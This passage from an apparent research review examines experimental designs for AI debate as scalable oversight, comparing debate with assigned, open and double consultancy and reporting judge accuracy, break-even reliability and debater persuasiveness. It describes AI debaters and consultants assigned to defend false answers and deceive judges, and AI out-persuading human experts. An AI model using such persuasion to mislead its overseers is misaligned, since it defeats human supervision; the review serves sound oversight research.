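More recent work on problems the judge can see tries to identify when an objection will help. Elasky and Nakasako (2026), in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, found that debate had no meaningful benefit over consultancy with two pairs of relatively weak models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal then tested five pairs, most of them stronger, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of the debater model wrote and defended a solution. Another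 copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution and argued accordingly. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labeled the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the copy that wrote the solution.

They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying incorrect ones. The F1 score for each group is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts the solutions that the judge rightly puts in the group, *FP* those it wrongly puts there, and *FN* those it wrongly leaves out. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The table gives the critic's effect in points, where one point is 0.01. Its last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution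 themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked (no critic, critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
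| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped the judge in the three pairs where it was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs where it did not help, it was at most 0.7 points better. The debater's lead in solving problems does not predict whether the critic helps. That lead was about nine points for both Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B, but the critic helped in only one of those pairs.

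The judge also had to check what the critic said. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a program that was supposed to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The program accepted any total of at least *n*, but the true minimum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that three nodes cannot give a total of 3, because the minimum is 5. The judge worked this out for itself and changed its verdict.

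In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when *n* was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, citing a special rule for 0 that did not exist in the code, and rejected the objection with high confidence.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study cannot show whether either would be enough alone. Even in the successful pairs, the judges' scores with a critic were within three points of the critic's own score, so an experimenter could have done about as well by dropping the judge and using the critic's verdict. That works because the critics chose which side to take. The study therefore shows that weaker judges can benefit from a better-informed opinion, but it provides little evidence about whether they can resist a skilled debater who has to defend a false answer.

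### Measuring the gap and varying it

The code pilots are another reason to measure the gap between debaters and judges rather than infer it from a cause, such as a lack of programming experience. Experimenters should measure it on the questions they will use in the debates.

Let *J* be the accuracy of judges who have everything that the debate's judges will have, such as a search engine or five minutes with the text, but no debaters. Let *E* be the accuracy of the debaters when they answer for themselves, before anyone assigns them a side. The gap is *E* − *J*. If judges reach accuracy *D* after a debate, the share of the gap that the debate closes is

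(*D* − *J*)/(*E* − *J*).

If the debaters always know the answer, raising the judge's accuracy from 50% to 70% closes 40% of the gap between the judge and the debaters. Raising it from 70% to 82% closes the same share, although the gain is 12 points instead of 20. Reporting the share makes it easier to compare studies with different gaps, but the share becomes unstable when the gap is small, so the raw accuracies should be reported too.

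To measure how much more the debaters know than the judge, an experiment should test both on the task that the judge will do. If the judge has to label a finished solution, the debaters should label solutions too. In the experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, models that solved 60% to 74% of problems classified solutions with 76% to 91% accuracy, so using their solving rate would have given the wrong gap between debaters and judge.

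Two further checks show what kind of gap the experiment has created:

- Give some judges the debaters' material. If they then match the debaters, they lacked only information. If they still do badly, they also lack time or skill. Kenton and colleagues used one set of graduate-level science questions both ways, once with nothing hidden and once with an expert's explanation that only the debaters could read, which allows a comparison on the same questions.
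- Count how often a dishonest consultant fools the judge. Skilled people did so 40% of the time in the story experiments by Michael and colleagues. If it almost never happens, the judge can already protect themselves, and an opponent has little to add.

Testing a single gap between debaters and judge shows only how debate performs at that gap, so the best design varies it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did this by keeping the transcripts from the Qwen3.5-122B debates and replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model. The judge's score without a critic rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score with one hardly changed (0.833 and 0.837), so the benefit of the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also reduced the benefit, to 7.3 points, mainly by raising its score without a critic. Part of the original benefit therefore came from instructions that had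 lowered the judge's score in the no-critic condition.

The same method works with people. Experimenters can randomly assign judges to spend no time, five minutes or half an hour with the story, then show them all the same written debate. Reusing the debate ensures that only the judges' knowledge differs, but it prevents the judges from asking questions. Skill is harder to vary, because programmers and non-programmers differ in many other ways. Teaching a random half of the non-programmers some basic programming would give a cleaner comparison, but only over a narrow range of skill.

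Testing judges at three levels of ability is much better than testing two, because debate may not help the weakest or the strongest judges. In these experiments, judges as capable as the debaters gained little or nothing, and the weakest judges often could not use what the debaters told them. A study that tests only these two extremes could find no benefit and miss the judges in between whom debate would help.

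## Choosing what to compare debate with

Experimenters have to choose what other judges will get instead of a debate, and the same debate can look like a success or a failure depending on that choice. In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, judges were 70.1% accurate after a debate and 60.0% accurate after hearing from an adviser who was right about half the time. But if the adviser had been right 80% of the time, a judge who believed everything the adviser claimed would have been 80% accurate, and debate would have looked worse by comparison.

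| Comparison condition | What the judge gets | What it shows if debate does better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and both answers | A debate is better than no help |
| Same judge, before the debate | The question and both answers, then a debate | Judges changed their minds in the right direction |
| Assigned consultancy | One adviser, who has to defend the correct answer half the time and the wrong one half the time | An opponent protects the judge from an adviser who may be lying |
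| Ensembled consultancy | One adviser at a time for each answer, with the two verdicts averaged | Debate does more than cancel out a judge's tendency to believe whoever is talking |
| Double consultancy | Both advisers' cases together, written without sight of each other | Judges benefit when debaters answer each other |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, who chooses which answer to defend | Debate is better than asking one AI system in the usual way |
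| Full access | Everything the debaters have | Debate rarely does better, so the shortfall shows what it failed to convey |

### No help and full access

Comparing judges who see a debate with judges who work alone is fair only if both have the same time and tools. Even then, as Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), a lone judge who can't read the debaters' text misses the facts in it as well as the arguments. The comparison therefore can't show how much the arguments help beyond the facts they contain.

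Carro and colleagues compared each judge's answers before and after the debate instead of using a separate group of lone judges. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction, which comparing two group averages would hide. For example, Rahman and colleagues found that judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

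In a before-and-after design, judges also get a second look at the question, and some may defend their first answer because they have committed to it. Comparing debate with another condition measured at the same two points helps separate these effects from the effect of debate. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, so a second look probably doesn't explain the gain from debate. It could still explain part of the gain if consultancy lowered accuracy enough to hide the benefit of thinking again. A group that answered twice with nothing in between would show how much a second look changes accuracy on its own.

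At the other extreme, the judge gets full access to the information. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, AI judges did better with the hidden article than with a debate about it. This condition works only when the judge lacks information, such as the text of a story, because experimenters can't simply give the judge a skill such as programming.

### One adviser instead of two debaters

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to test whether an opponent adds anything. In their study, either people or GPT-4 argued, and all the judges were human. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: twelve members of New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and one master's student.

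In consultancy, the judge saw both answers and decided when to stop, just as in a debate. The consultant could write up to 1,500 characters per round, of which 500 could be quotations from the story. These limits were twice those for each debater, so that judges could receive the same amount of text and evidence per round in both conditions. Otherwise, debate might have done better simply because it gave judges more to read.

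| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotations per round (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Across the 413 sessions, judges were most accurate in human debates, which were also about a third shorter than human consultancies. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a lone consultant must support every claim with quotations.

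The average for human consultancy combines sessions with honest and dishonest consultants. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with an honest one, which is slightly better than in debate. The advantage of debate therefore came entirely from the sessions in which a lone consultant would have been lying.

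With GPT-4 the pattern was reversed. Judges were 87% accurate when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% accurate when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that judges could tell from GPT-4's clumsy lies that it had been assigned the wrong answer, while an honest but unconvincing consultant left them in doubt. GPT-4 also quoted little, and 26% of its quotations in consultancy and 35% in debate repeated earlier ones. The near tie between GPT-4's debates and consultancies is therefore little evidence of how the two methods would compare if the AI system could lie well.

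The researchers then read every human session that had ended in a wrong verdict and labeled the causes, allowing several per verdict. The percentages below are shares of about 25 wrong verdicts in consultancy and 24 in debate.

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | Not applicable |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
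| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest side did not respond to its opponent | 0% | 21% |

Michael and colleagues predict from this that more skilled debaters should overlook less evidence, which would remove many of the mistakes in debate, while more skilled consultants should hide evidence better, which would add to the mistakes in consultancy. The argument is plausible but incomplete because, as the researchers acknowledge, dishonest debaters would improve too. The researchers also knew the right answers when they labeled the mistakes, which makes missed evidence easier to notice.

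The conditions also started at different times, which makes them harder to compare. Data collection lasted from February to August 2023, but consultancy began only in June and the GPT-4 sessions in July, and the group of debaters changed during the study. By summer, the participants had more practice at judging, which would raise judges' accuracy in consultancy, and at lying, which would lower it. The researchers checked their results with partial controls, but a new study should run all its conditions from the first day.

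### Two advisers who never answer each other

In a debate, unlike in a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the two, and sees each side respond to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* introduces two conditions that separate the effects of these differences, using AI debaters and an AI judge.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears one consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the experimenter averages the results. Suppose a judge who tends to believe whoever is talking gives answer A a probability of 80% after hearing A's consultant, and gives answer B 70% after hearing B's. The second session leaves A with 30%, so A's average is (80% + 30%)/2 = 55%, and A wins narrowly. Averaging cancels out the judge's credulity and keeps the small difference in how convincing the two cases were. Credulity was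 a problem in this study, where the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before the researchers retrained it.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither adviser has seen the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy should therefore come from the debaters' replies to each other. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between single consultancy and debate, so most of the benefit of debate in this experiment came from hearing both sides. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had trained the advisers to win single consultancies and the debaters to win debates.

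A second adviser was less useful in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the judge could see the whole problem. In a preliminary test on programming problems, two independent consultants still helped the judge less than debate did, for the pair of models in which a critic had helped. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. But the critic had seen the solution before writing that statement, so it was already a reply. The tasks may explain the different results, because two advisers can give a judge who can't read a story the facts from both sides, but a judge who already has all the facts needs somebody to check the solution.

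### The objection to an adviser who lies half the time

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) objects that assigned consultancy is a poor comparison for debate because the expert is given an answer to defend at random, and nobody would choose to use an AI system that way. Sudhir and colleagues similarly argue that a win for debate over assigned consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, concede that assigned consultancy was probably a weak comparison.

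Michael and colleagues chose the condition to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which the AI system has learned to mislead its raters. Assigning the wrong answer half the time makes such deception common enough to study. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy. But in ordinary use the model picks the answer and is usually right, so this resemblance supports open consultancy more than the assigned version.

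A researcher who worked on the consultancy experiments gave a more practical defense in a reply to Roger. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything. Setting the rate at 50% makes blind agreement no better than guessing, so any accuracy above 50% must come from what the judge learns during the session. The researcher added that open consultancy should be compared with an equally open form of debate. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for learning how to make debate work, but not for finding the best way to use an untrusted expert.

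Sudhir and colleagues propose changing the measure as well as the comparison. Their example of what is wrong with judge accuracy is a method in which the AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. With a model that is usually truthful, this gives high accuracy and no oversight at all. They measure instead how much better the system does by telling the truth. Let *t* be the probability that the judge gives to the system's answer when the system argues for the true one, and *f* the probability when it argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

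log *t* − log *f*.

If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, *t* and *f* are both 1, so the difference is zero and the system gains nothing by being honest.

One test of the measure used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a calculator that only some of the debaters and advisers could use. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than both a judge working alone and a judge who read a single argument without asking questions, which suggests that talking to the adviser made this judge easier to mislead. This was a small demonstration with one weak judge model, so the ranking may not hold for people.

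The choice of measure matters less than the criticism implies if the system earns one point for convincing the judge and none for failing. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, consultants won 84% of the time when they defended the correct answer and 63% of the time when they defended the incorrect one, an advantage of 21 percentage points for the truth. In debate, the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%, an advantage of 40 percentage points. With this scoring, the advantage is always 2*A* − 1, where *A* is judge accuracy averaged equally over correct and incorrect assignments. Ranking methods by *A* therefore also ranks them by how strongly they reward honesty. Assigned consultancy is a reasonable comparison for measuring that reward, but it can't show which method would give a user more correct answers.

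### Advisers and debaters who choose their side

Roger proposes instead to train an adviser to be as convincing as possible, let it choose which answer to defend, and use its choice as the final answer. If the best argument for the true answer is more convincing than the best argument for the false one, even a deceptive adviser can earn its reward only by defending the true one.

In one of Roger's examples, the judge understands only Spanish quotations, and the adviser doesn't know this. A debate helps only when the decisive quotation is in Spanish, and otherwise the judge has to guess. The adviser sees only that the judge sometimes recognizes the truth for no obvious reason, so its best policy is to defend the truth every time. Its choices are therefore more accurate than the judge's verdicts.

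The argument fails when the false answer is easier to defend. The trained adviser will then choose the false answer every time, while an adviser assigned a side at random would argue for the true one half the time. A commenter on the post doubted that non-experts could favor the truth without hearing a reply, since they might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, whereas a debate would make them compare the two. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable systems, but thought it was an open question when the difference would begin to matter.

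Kenton and colleagues tested a simpler version with an untrained adviser, in which the judge still gave the final verdict. They also introduced open debate, in which one debater defends its preferred answer and an opponent takes the other. They drew both conditions from sessions they had already run. They asked the debater model each question directly and kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched its choice. For open debate, they reused the debates and marked which debater was defending the preferred answer. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

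Judges agreed with the model's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. On questions with a hidden article, this made open consultancy more accurate overall. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

The difference appeared when the model had chosen wrongly. In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though somewhat worse at accepting right ones. An average can obscure this trade-off. Suppose, for example, that the model is right 85% of the time.

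| Invented data | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 10% | 78% |
| Open debate | 80% | 50% | 75.5% |

A user who only wants correct answers should prefer the consultant in this case, and would get even more of them by accepting everything it says. But if the verdicts are used as training rewards, the consultant gets as much reward for a wrong answer as for a right one, and only debate rewards the system more for being right.

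Later work with AI judges found a similar benefit in catching mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with open consultancy throughout, so no model has to defend a solution it rejects. In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions with the critic than without it, and rejected about as many correct ones.

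### How reliable an adviser must be to match debate

Experimenters who have run only assigned consultancy can still estimate how debate would compare with a more reliable adviser. They need judge accuracy separately for correct and incorrect consultants, and Rahman and colleagues published the figures for this. Judges were right in 183 of 218 sessions with a correct consultant (84%) and in 86 of 230 sessions with an incorrect one (37%). If a consultant is correct in a share *q* of sessions and judges respond as they did in the study, their expected accuracy is

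0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*).

This equals debate's 70.1% when *q* is about 70%. Debate beats a less reliable consultant and loses to a more reliable one.

| Consultant is correct | Judge's expected accuracy with consultant | Accuracy if the judge always agrees | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |

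Judges who knew that the consultant was right 70% of the time might do better than the table suggests. In 1,000 sessions, the consultant would be right in 700 and wrong in 300. Judges who behaved like those in the study would reject about 112 of the correct answers and 112 of the incorrect ones, so their rejections would be right only half the time. The rejections with the weakest grounds are probably wrong more often than right. A judge who knew the rate could reject the consultant's answer only when there was good evidence against it, which would raise accuracy above 70%.

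A consultant that chooses its own answer will tend to make mistakes on difficult questions, where the judge is also likely to struggle. This raises the break-even point. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers the model had chosen than wrong answers it had to defend. If judges caught only 25% of the consultant's mistakes instead of 37%, the consultant would have to be right about 77% of the time to match debate. Chance variation in the debate result alone could also move the estimate of the break-even point by about nine points in either direction.

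The break-even point depends on how well the adviser lies and how well the debaters argue, so it will differ between studies. For the human sessions of Michael and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 86%, assuming that half their consultants were honest. With debaters that skilled, a lone adviser would have to be much more reliable before a judge could do without the opponent.

### Gains that come from deferring to the model

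Another problem is that people can appear to supervise a usually correct adviser well when they are mostly agreeing with it. *Confirmation bias* reexamines the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either did alone. That looks like evidence that the participants could tell when the assistant was wrong.

The same result can arise if people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer on the rest. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers on a four-option exam and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%, while the model scores 70%. If the model is also 70% accurate on the questions the person doesn't know, the two together score 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%, without the person checking any of the model's answers. Once the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the two together no longer outscore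 the model alone.

The transcripts fit this explanation. On exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong (p = 0.013), and they did best when they sent none. Repeating the trial with a stronger model showed the same pattern. But difficult questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't prove that people followed the rule. The researchers conclude only that it may explain part of the gain. They found no such pattern for questions about long stories, where participants rarely knew the answer themselves.

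They then ran two experiments using questions that participants would rarely know the answers to. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking freely with GPT-3.5. Half also saw an argument that the model had written for each answer. The model alone was 75% accurate. People who only talked with it were 69% accurate, which was significantly worse, and those who also saw the arguments were 73% accurate, which was not significantly different from the model. Seeing arguments for both answers may have reduced the accuracy people lost by overruling the model, but it did not make them more accurate than the model.

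Participants in the main experiment had much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This group was 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the others (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no more correct answers than accepting every answer would have.

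The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took the lack of contradictory evidence as support for the answer, although experts judged that only 39% of the guiding questions on those items were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth. This matters for the judge in the break-even example, who needs to know when to overrule a usually reliable adviser.

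Neither experiment tested a debate in which the sides answer each other, so the results don't show that debate would fail. But the researchers knew of no published test in which people using any oversight method had done better than people using open consultancy with a leading model as the consultant. The newer human study by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because its consultant also had to defend an assigned answer.

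### Which conditions to run

A study of whether debate could train honest AI systems should include assigned consultancy, because it shows how often lies succeed without an opponent. A study of whether debate would help people use AI systems needs open consultancy, with judges who know roughly how reliable the adviser is. Double consultancy is worth the effort mainly when the researchers want to know why debate works. Asking every judge for an answer at the start takes little time and provides the before-and-after comparison in all of these studies.

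Whenever an adviser chooses its own answer, researchers should also report the score a judge would get by always agreeing with it. When a study uses a single adviser, they should report judge accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice, so that readers can work out the break-even point for an AI system more or less reliable than the one studied.

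## Choosing the debaters and the rules of the exchange

Any comparison between debate and another method depends on how well the debaters argue. Debate may do worse than the other method because the honest debaters missed the best evidence, or better because the dishonest ones lied badly. Results from weak debaters are therefore poor evidence about strong ones, and experimenters should deliberately vary debater skill.

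### Making debaters stronger and measuring the effect

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues made language models from 2023 more persuasive debaters, mainly through best-of-N sampling. The debater wrote up to 32 versions of each speech, and another model, which could not see the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. The researchers also had a model criticize drafts so that the debater could revise them, but this helped less.

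They measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge chose a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued both sides. Twenty debaters, built from four models with different settings, met in a tournament. Khan and colleagues converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability

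1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 76% of the time. These ratings don't require an answer key, so a developer could also use them on questions that nobody can check.

With an answer key, each debater can have two ratings: *C* for when it defends the correct answer and *I* for when it defends the incorrect one. If the debater faces a copy of itself, the predicted judge accuracy is

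1/(1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400)).

Accuracy depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so if a better model gains 100 points on both, the judge is no more accurate. In the tournament, however, the difference grew with overall skill, and an AI judge was more accurate on 400 new questions when the debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

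They then tested people on their best setup, in which GPT-4 Turbo chose from 16 versions of each speech. In the main test, 21 trained judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions.

| Condition | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

With human judges, debate beat consultancy both with questions from the judge (p = 0.048) and without them (p = 0.001).

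The evidence that stronger debaters help human judges is weaker. In several rounds of testing with GPT-4 models, people were 86% to 92% accurate after a debate. As expected, they were less accurate than in any of these rounds in a separate test with debaters based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. But those two debaters produced very similar results even though their ratings were 139 points apart. This suggests that people and AI judges find different things persuasive. The tests also used different questions.

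Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2024, using only AI judges. They rated five debaters on their opening statements. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, stronger debaters led to somewhat higher accuracy. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy changed little. Letting a debater pick the best of four speeches raised its rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy.

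Debaters' use of quotations may explain part of this difference. The stronger debaters in Khan and colleagues' tournament used more genuine quotes and invented fewer, which helps a judge who can't see the story but not one who already has all the facts. The studies also differed in who picked the speeches. Kenton and colleagues let the debater model pick its own, while Khan and colleagues mostly used the same model to pick speeches and judge them. Accuracy rose less when Khan and colleagues used a different model to pick.

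Both studies measured accuracy with equally skilled debaters, but a study should also pair strong debaters with weak ones. Suppose that defending the truth is worth 200 rating points. The judge is then right 76% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, but only 50% of the time when the dishonest debater is rated 200 points above the honest one. Testing three skill levels on each side would show how large the mismatch can be before debate stops working. Experimenters should measure the skill levels on separate questions, preferably with human judges.

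### Debaters who lie badly

A debate is too easy for the judge if the dishonest debater can't or won't make a good case. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges easily saw through GPT-4's lies when it acted as a consultant. They also gave GPT-4 debaters 1.6 out of 5 for responding to their opponents' arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

Some models gave up entirely. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, even after explicit instructions not to. They blamed training that had rewarded honesty. If the dishonest debater concedes in a share *c* of debates and the judge is otherwise right with probability *p*, measured accuracy is

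*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

If the debater assigned the wrong answer concedes in 10% of debates, a judge who is right in all of those and in 75% of the others will appear to be 77.5% accurate. Leaving out the conceded debates doesn't fully solve the problem, because models probably concede most often when the wrong answer is hardest to defend. Experimenters should report the result with and without the conceded debates.

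Concessions can also mislead researchers who are trying to improve debaters' instructions. When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest debater advice on deception, judges became more accurate, usually because the debater had admitted to defending the wrong answer. A small change to the consultant's instructions also caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Khan and colleagues recommend giving both debaters the same instructions and choosing the wording that wins the most debates rather than the one that makes judges most accurate. For one model, having the debater repeat its assigned answer before the debate reduced concessions.

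A debater's own beliefs can also affect its performance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' views on subjective questions, then had them argue for or against those views. The models were more persuasive when they agreed with their assigned position. On factual questions, the same effect would help the honest debater when the model knew the answer and hurt it when the model was mistaken. Experimenters can measure this by asking the model each question before the debate, then reporting judge accuracy separately for questions it answered correctly and those it didn't.

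Surprisingly, arguments that went against the models' beliefs were judged to be of higher quality in the same study's side-by-side comparisons. A panel that rates the dishonest side's writing might therefore miss that side's disadvantage. Win rates and a comparison of honest and dishonest consultants are better checks. If judges believe honest consultants less often than they detect dishonest ones, the experiment needs more convincing dishonest consultants.

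### People or AI systems as debaters

People can be much better at lying than GPT-4 was. Michael and colleagues ranked their debaters by the probability judges gave their answers, and held regular sessions to discuss tactics. Dishonest consultants learned to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, and to appear cooperative when judges became suspicious. This approach was slow, and the project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

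*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) weakens the case for using people as stand-ins for highly capable AI systems. People rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included randomly chosen laypeople, laypeople selected in a tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, some of whom received coaching. The selected laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned bonuses based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI, averaging about £8 per conversation. The AI systems were still more persuasive than the human experts.

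A judge who can resist skilled human liars may therefore still be vulnerable to existing AI systems. But the study measured changes in political attitudes, which have no answer key, and the persuader had no opponent, so the conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate. They can't show whether an AI system would also be better at defending a false answer against someone who knows the facts.

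AI debaters are now the better choice for the main experiment because experimenters can adjust their skill and generate a new debate for every judge. A smaller set of debates between people is still useful because people will defend a false answer when asked, can explain their tactics afterward, and may find a dishonest strategy that the AI debaters missed. If judges do worse with dishonest human debaters than with dishonest AI ones, the AI debaters are not strong enough yet.

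### Experts with money at stake

Another way to motivate a debater to lie is to pay them when participants answer incorrectly. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested this in *Nothing But the Truth?*, a study of how jurors respond to competing experts. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a math problem from the SAT, a US college admission test. They gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, the experimenters picked two people at random and showed them the correct answer. One of these "experts" earned 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every participant who answered incorrectly. Everyone knew about the arrangement, but the participants didn't know which expert was paid for correct answers.

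In the simplest version, each expert could only announce an answer. Participants did better than a control group working alone, although economic theory predicts that they would ignore the experts, because lying carried no penalty and they couldn't tell whom to trust. The improvement came from problems on which both experts told the truth, since participants tended to believe an answer that both gave. On those problems, the expert who profited from participants' mistakes had passed up a chance to mislead them. Paying a debater to mislead people therefore doesn't guarantee that the debater will lie, so an experiment that needs someone to defend the wrong answer should assign it to one of the debaters.

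In another version, the experts each had three turns to give reasons and respond to each other. They could write their own reasons or choose from a list of correct and incorrect ones. Participants read the exchange before answering. They always saw the experts disagree, so they could no longer rely on agreement, but they did better than participants who heard only the answers. Parrish and colleagues found no such benefit from arguments about stories. The results may differ because participants could check a reason about a short math problem for themselves.

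*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) compared participants with high and low SAT math scores. A gap remained between the two groups when they heard only the experts' answers, but it closed when they heard the experts' reasons. Participants still did worse on hard problems than on easy ones. A debate experiment that used only easy problems could therefore exaggerate how much arguments help less skilled judges.

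The 2008 study also tested penalties for lying. The fines ranged from $1 to $15, while an expert could earn at most about $5.50 by misleading a typical group. Small fines could improve participants' answers as much as large ones. In other versions, the experimenters checked the experts' statements always or half the time and replaced false ones with the correct answer. As expected, this helped, because the participants then received the answer itself. Verified quotes in a debate are a weaker safeguard because they guarantee only that the words are in the source.

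Competing experts can also make people distrust experts in general. *Expert Evidence*, a page on Margaret Kovera's website, summarizes research in which one expert criticized another's flawed methods. Jurors became more skeptical of expert evidence without becoming better at recognizing flawed research. A debate judge who reacts this way will stay near 50% confidence no matter how good the honest side's case is. Experimenters can detect this by varying the strength of the honest debater's evidence and checking whether judges' confidence changes with it.

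### Speaking order, timing and position

Michael and colleagues settled most of their debate rules in pilot sessions in 2022. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time so that neither could set the terms of the discussion. This also forced the dishonest debater to invent a convincing account without first seeing the honest one. After the opening, the debaters took turns because this made the argument easier for the judge to follow.

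When debaters take turns, the second speaker may have an advantage, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports a significant one. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between taking turns and speaking simultaneously. This doesn't rule out an advantage, because if the honest debater speaks second half the time, the advantage can help both sides equally and leave average accuracy unchanged. Experimenters should therefore randomize the order and report accuracy separately for debates in which the honest debater spoke first and those in which they spoke second.

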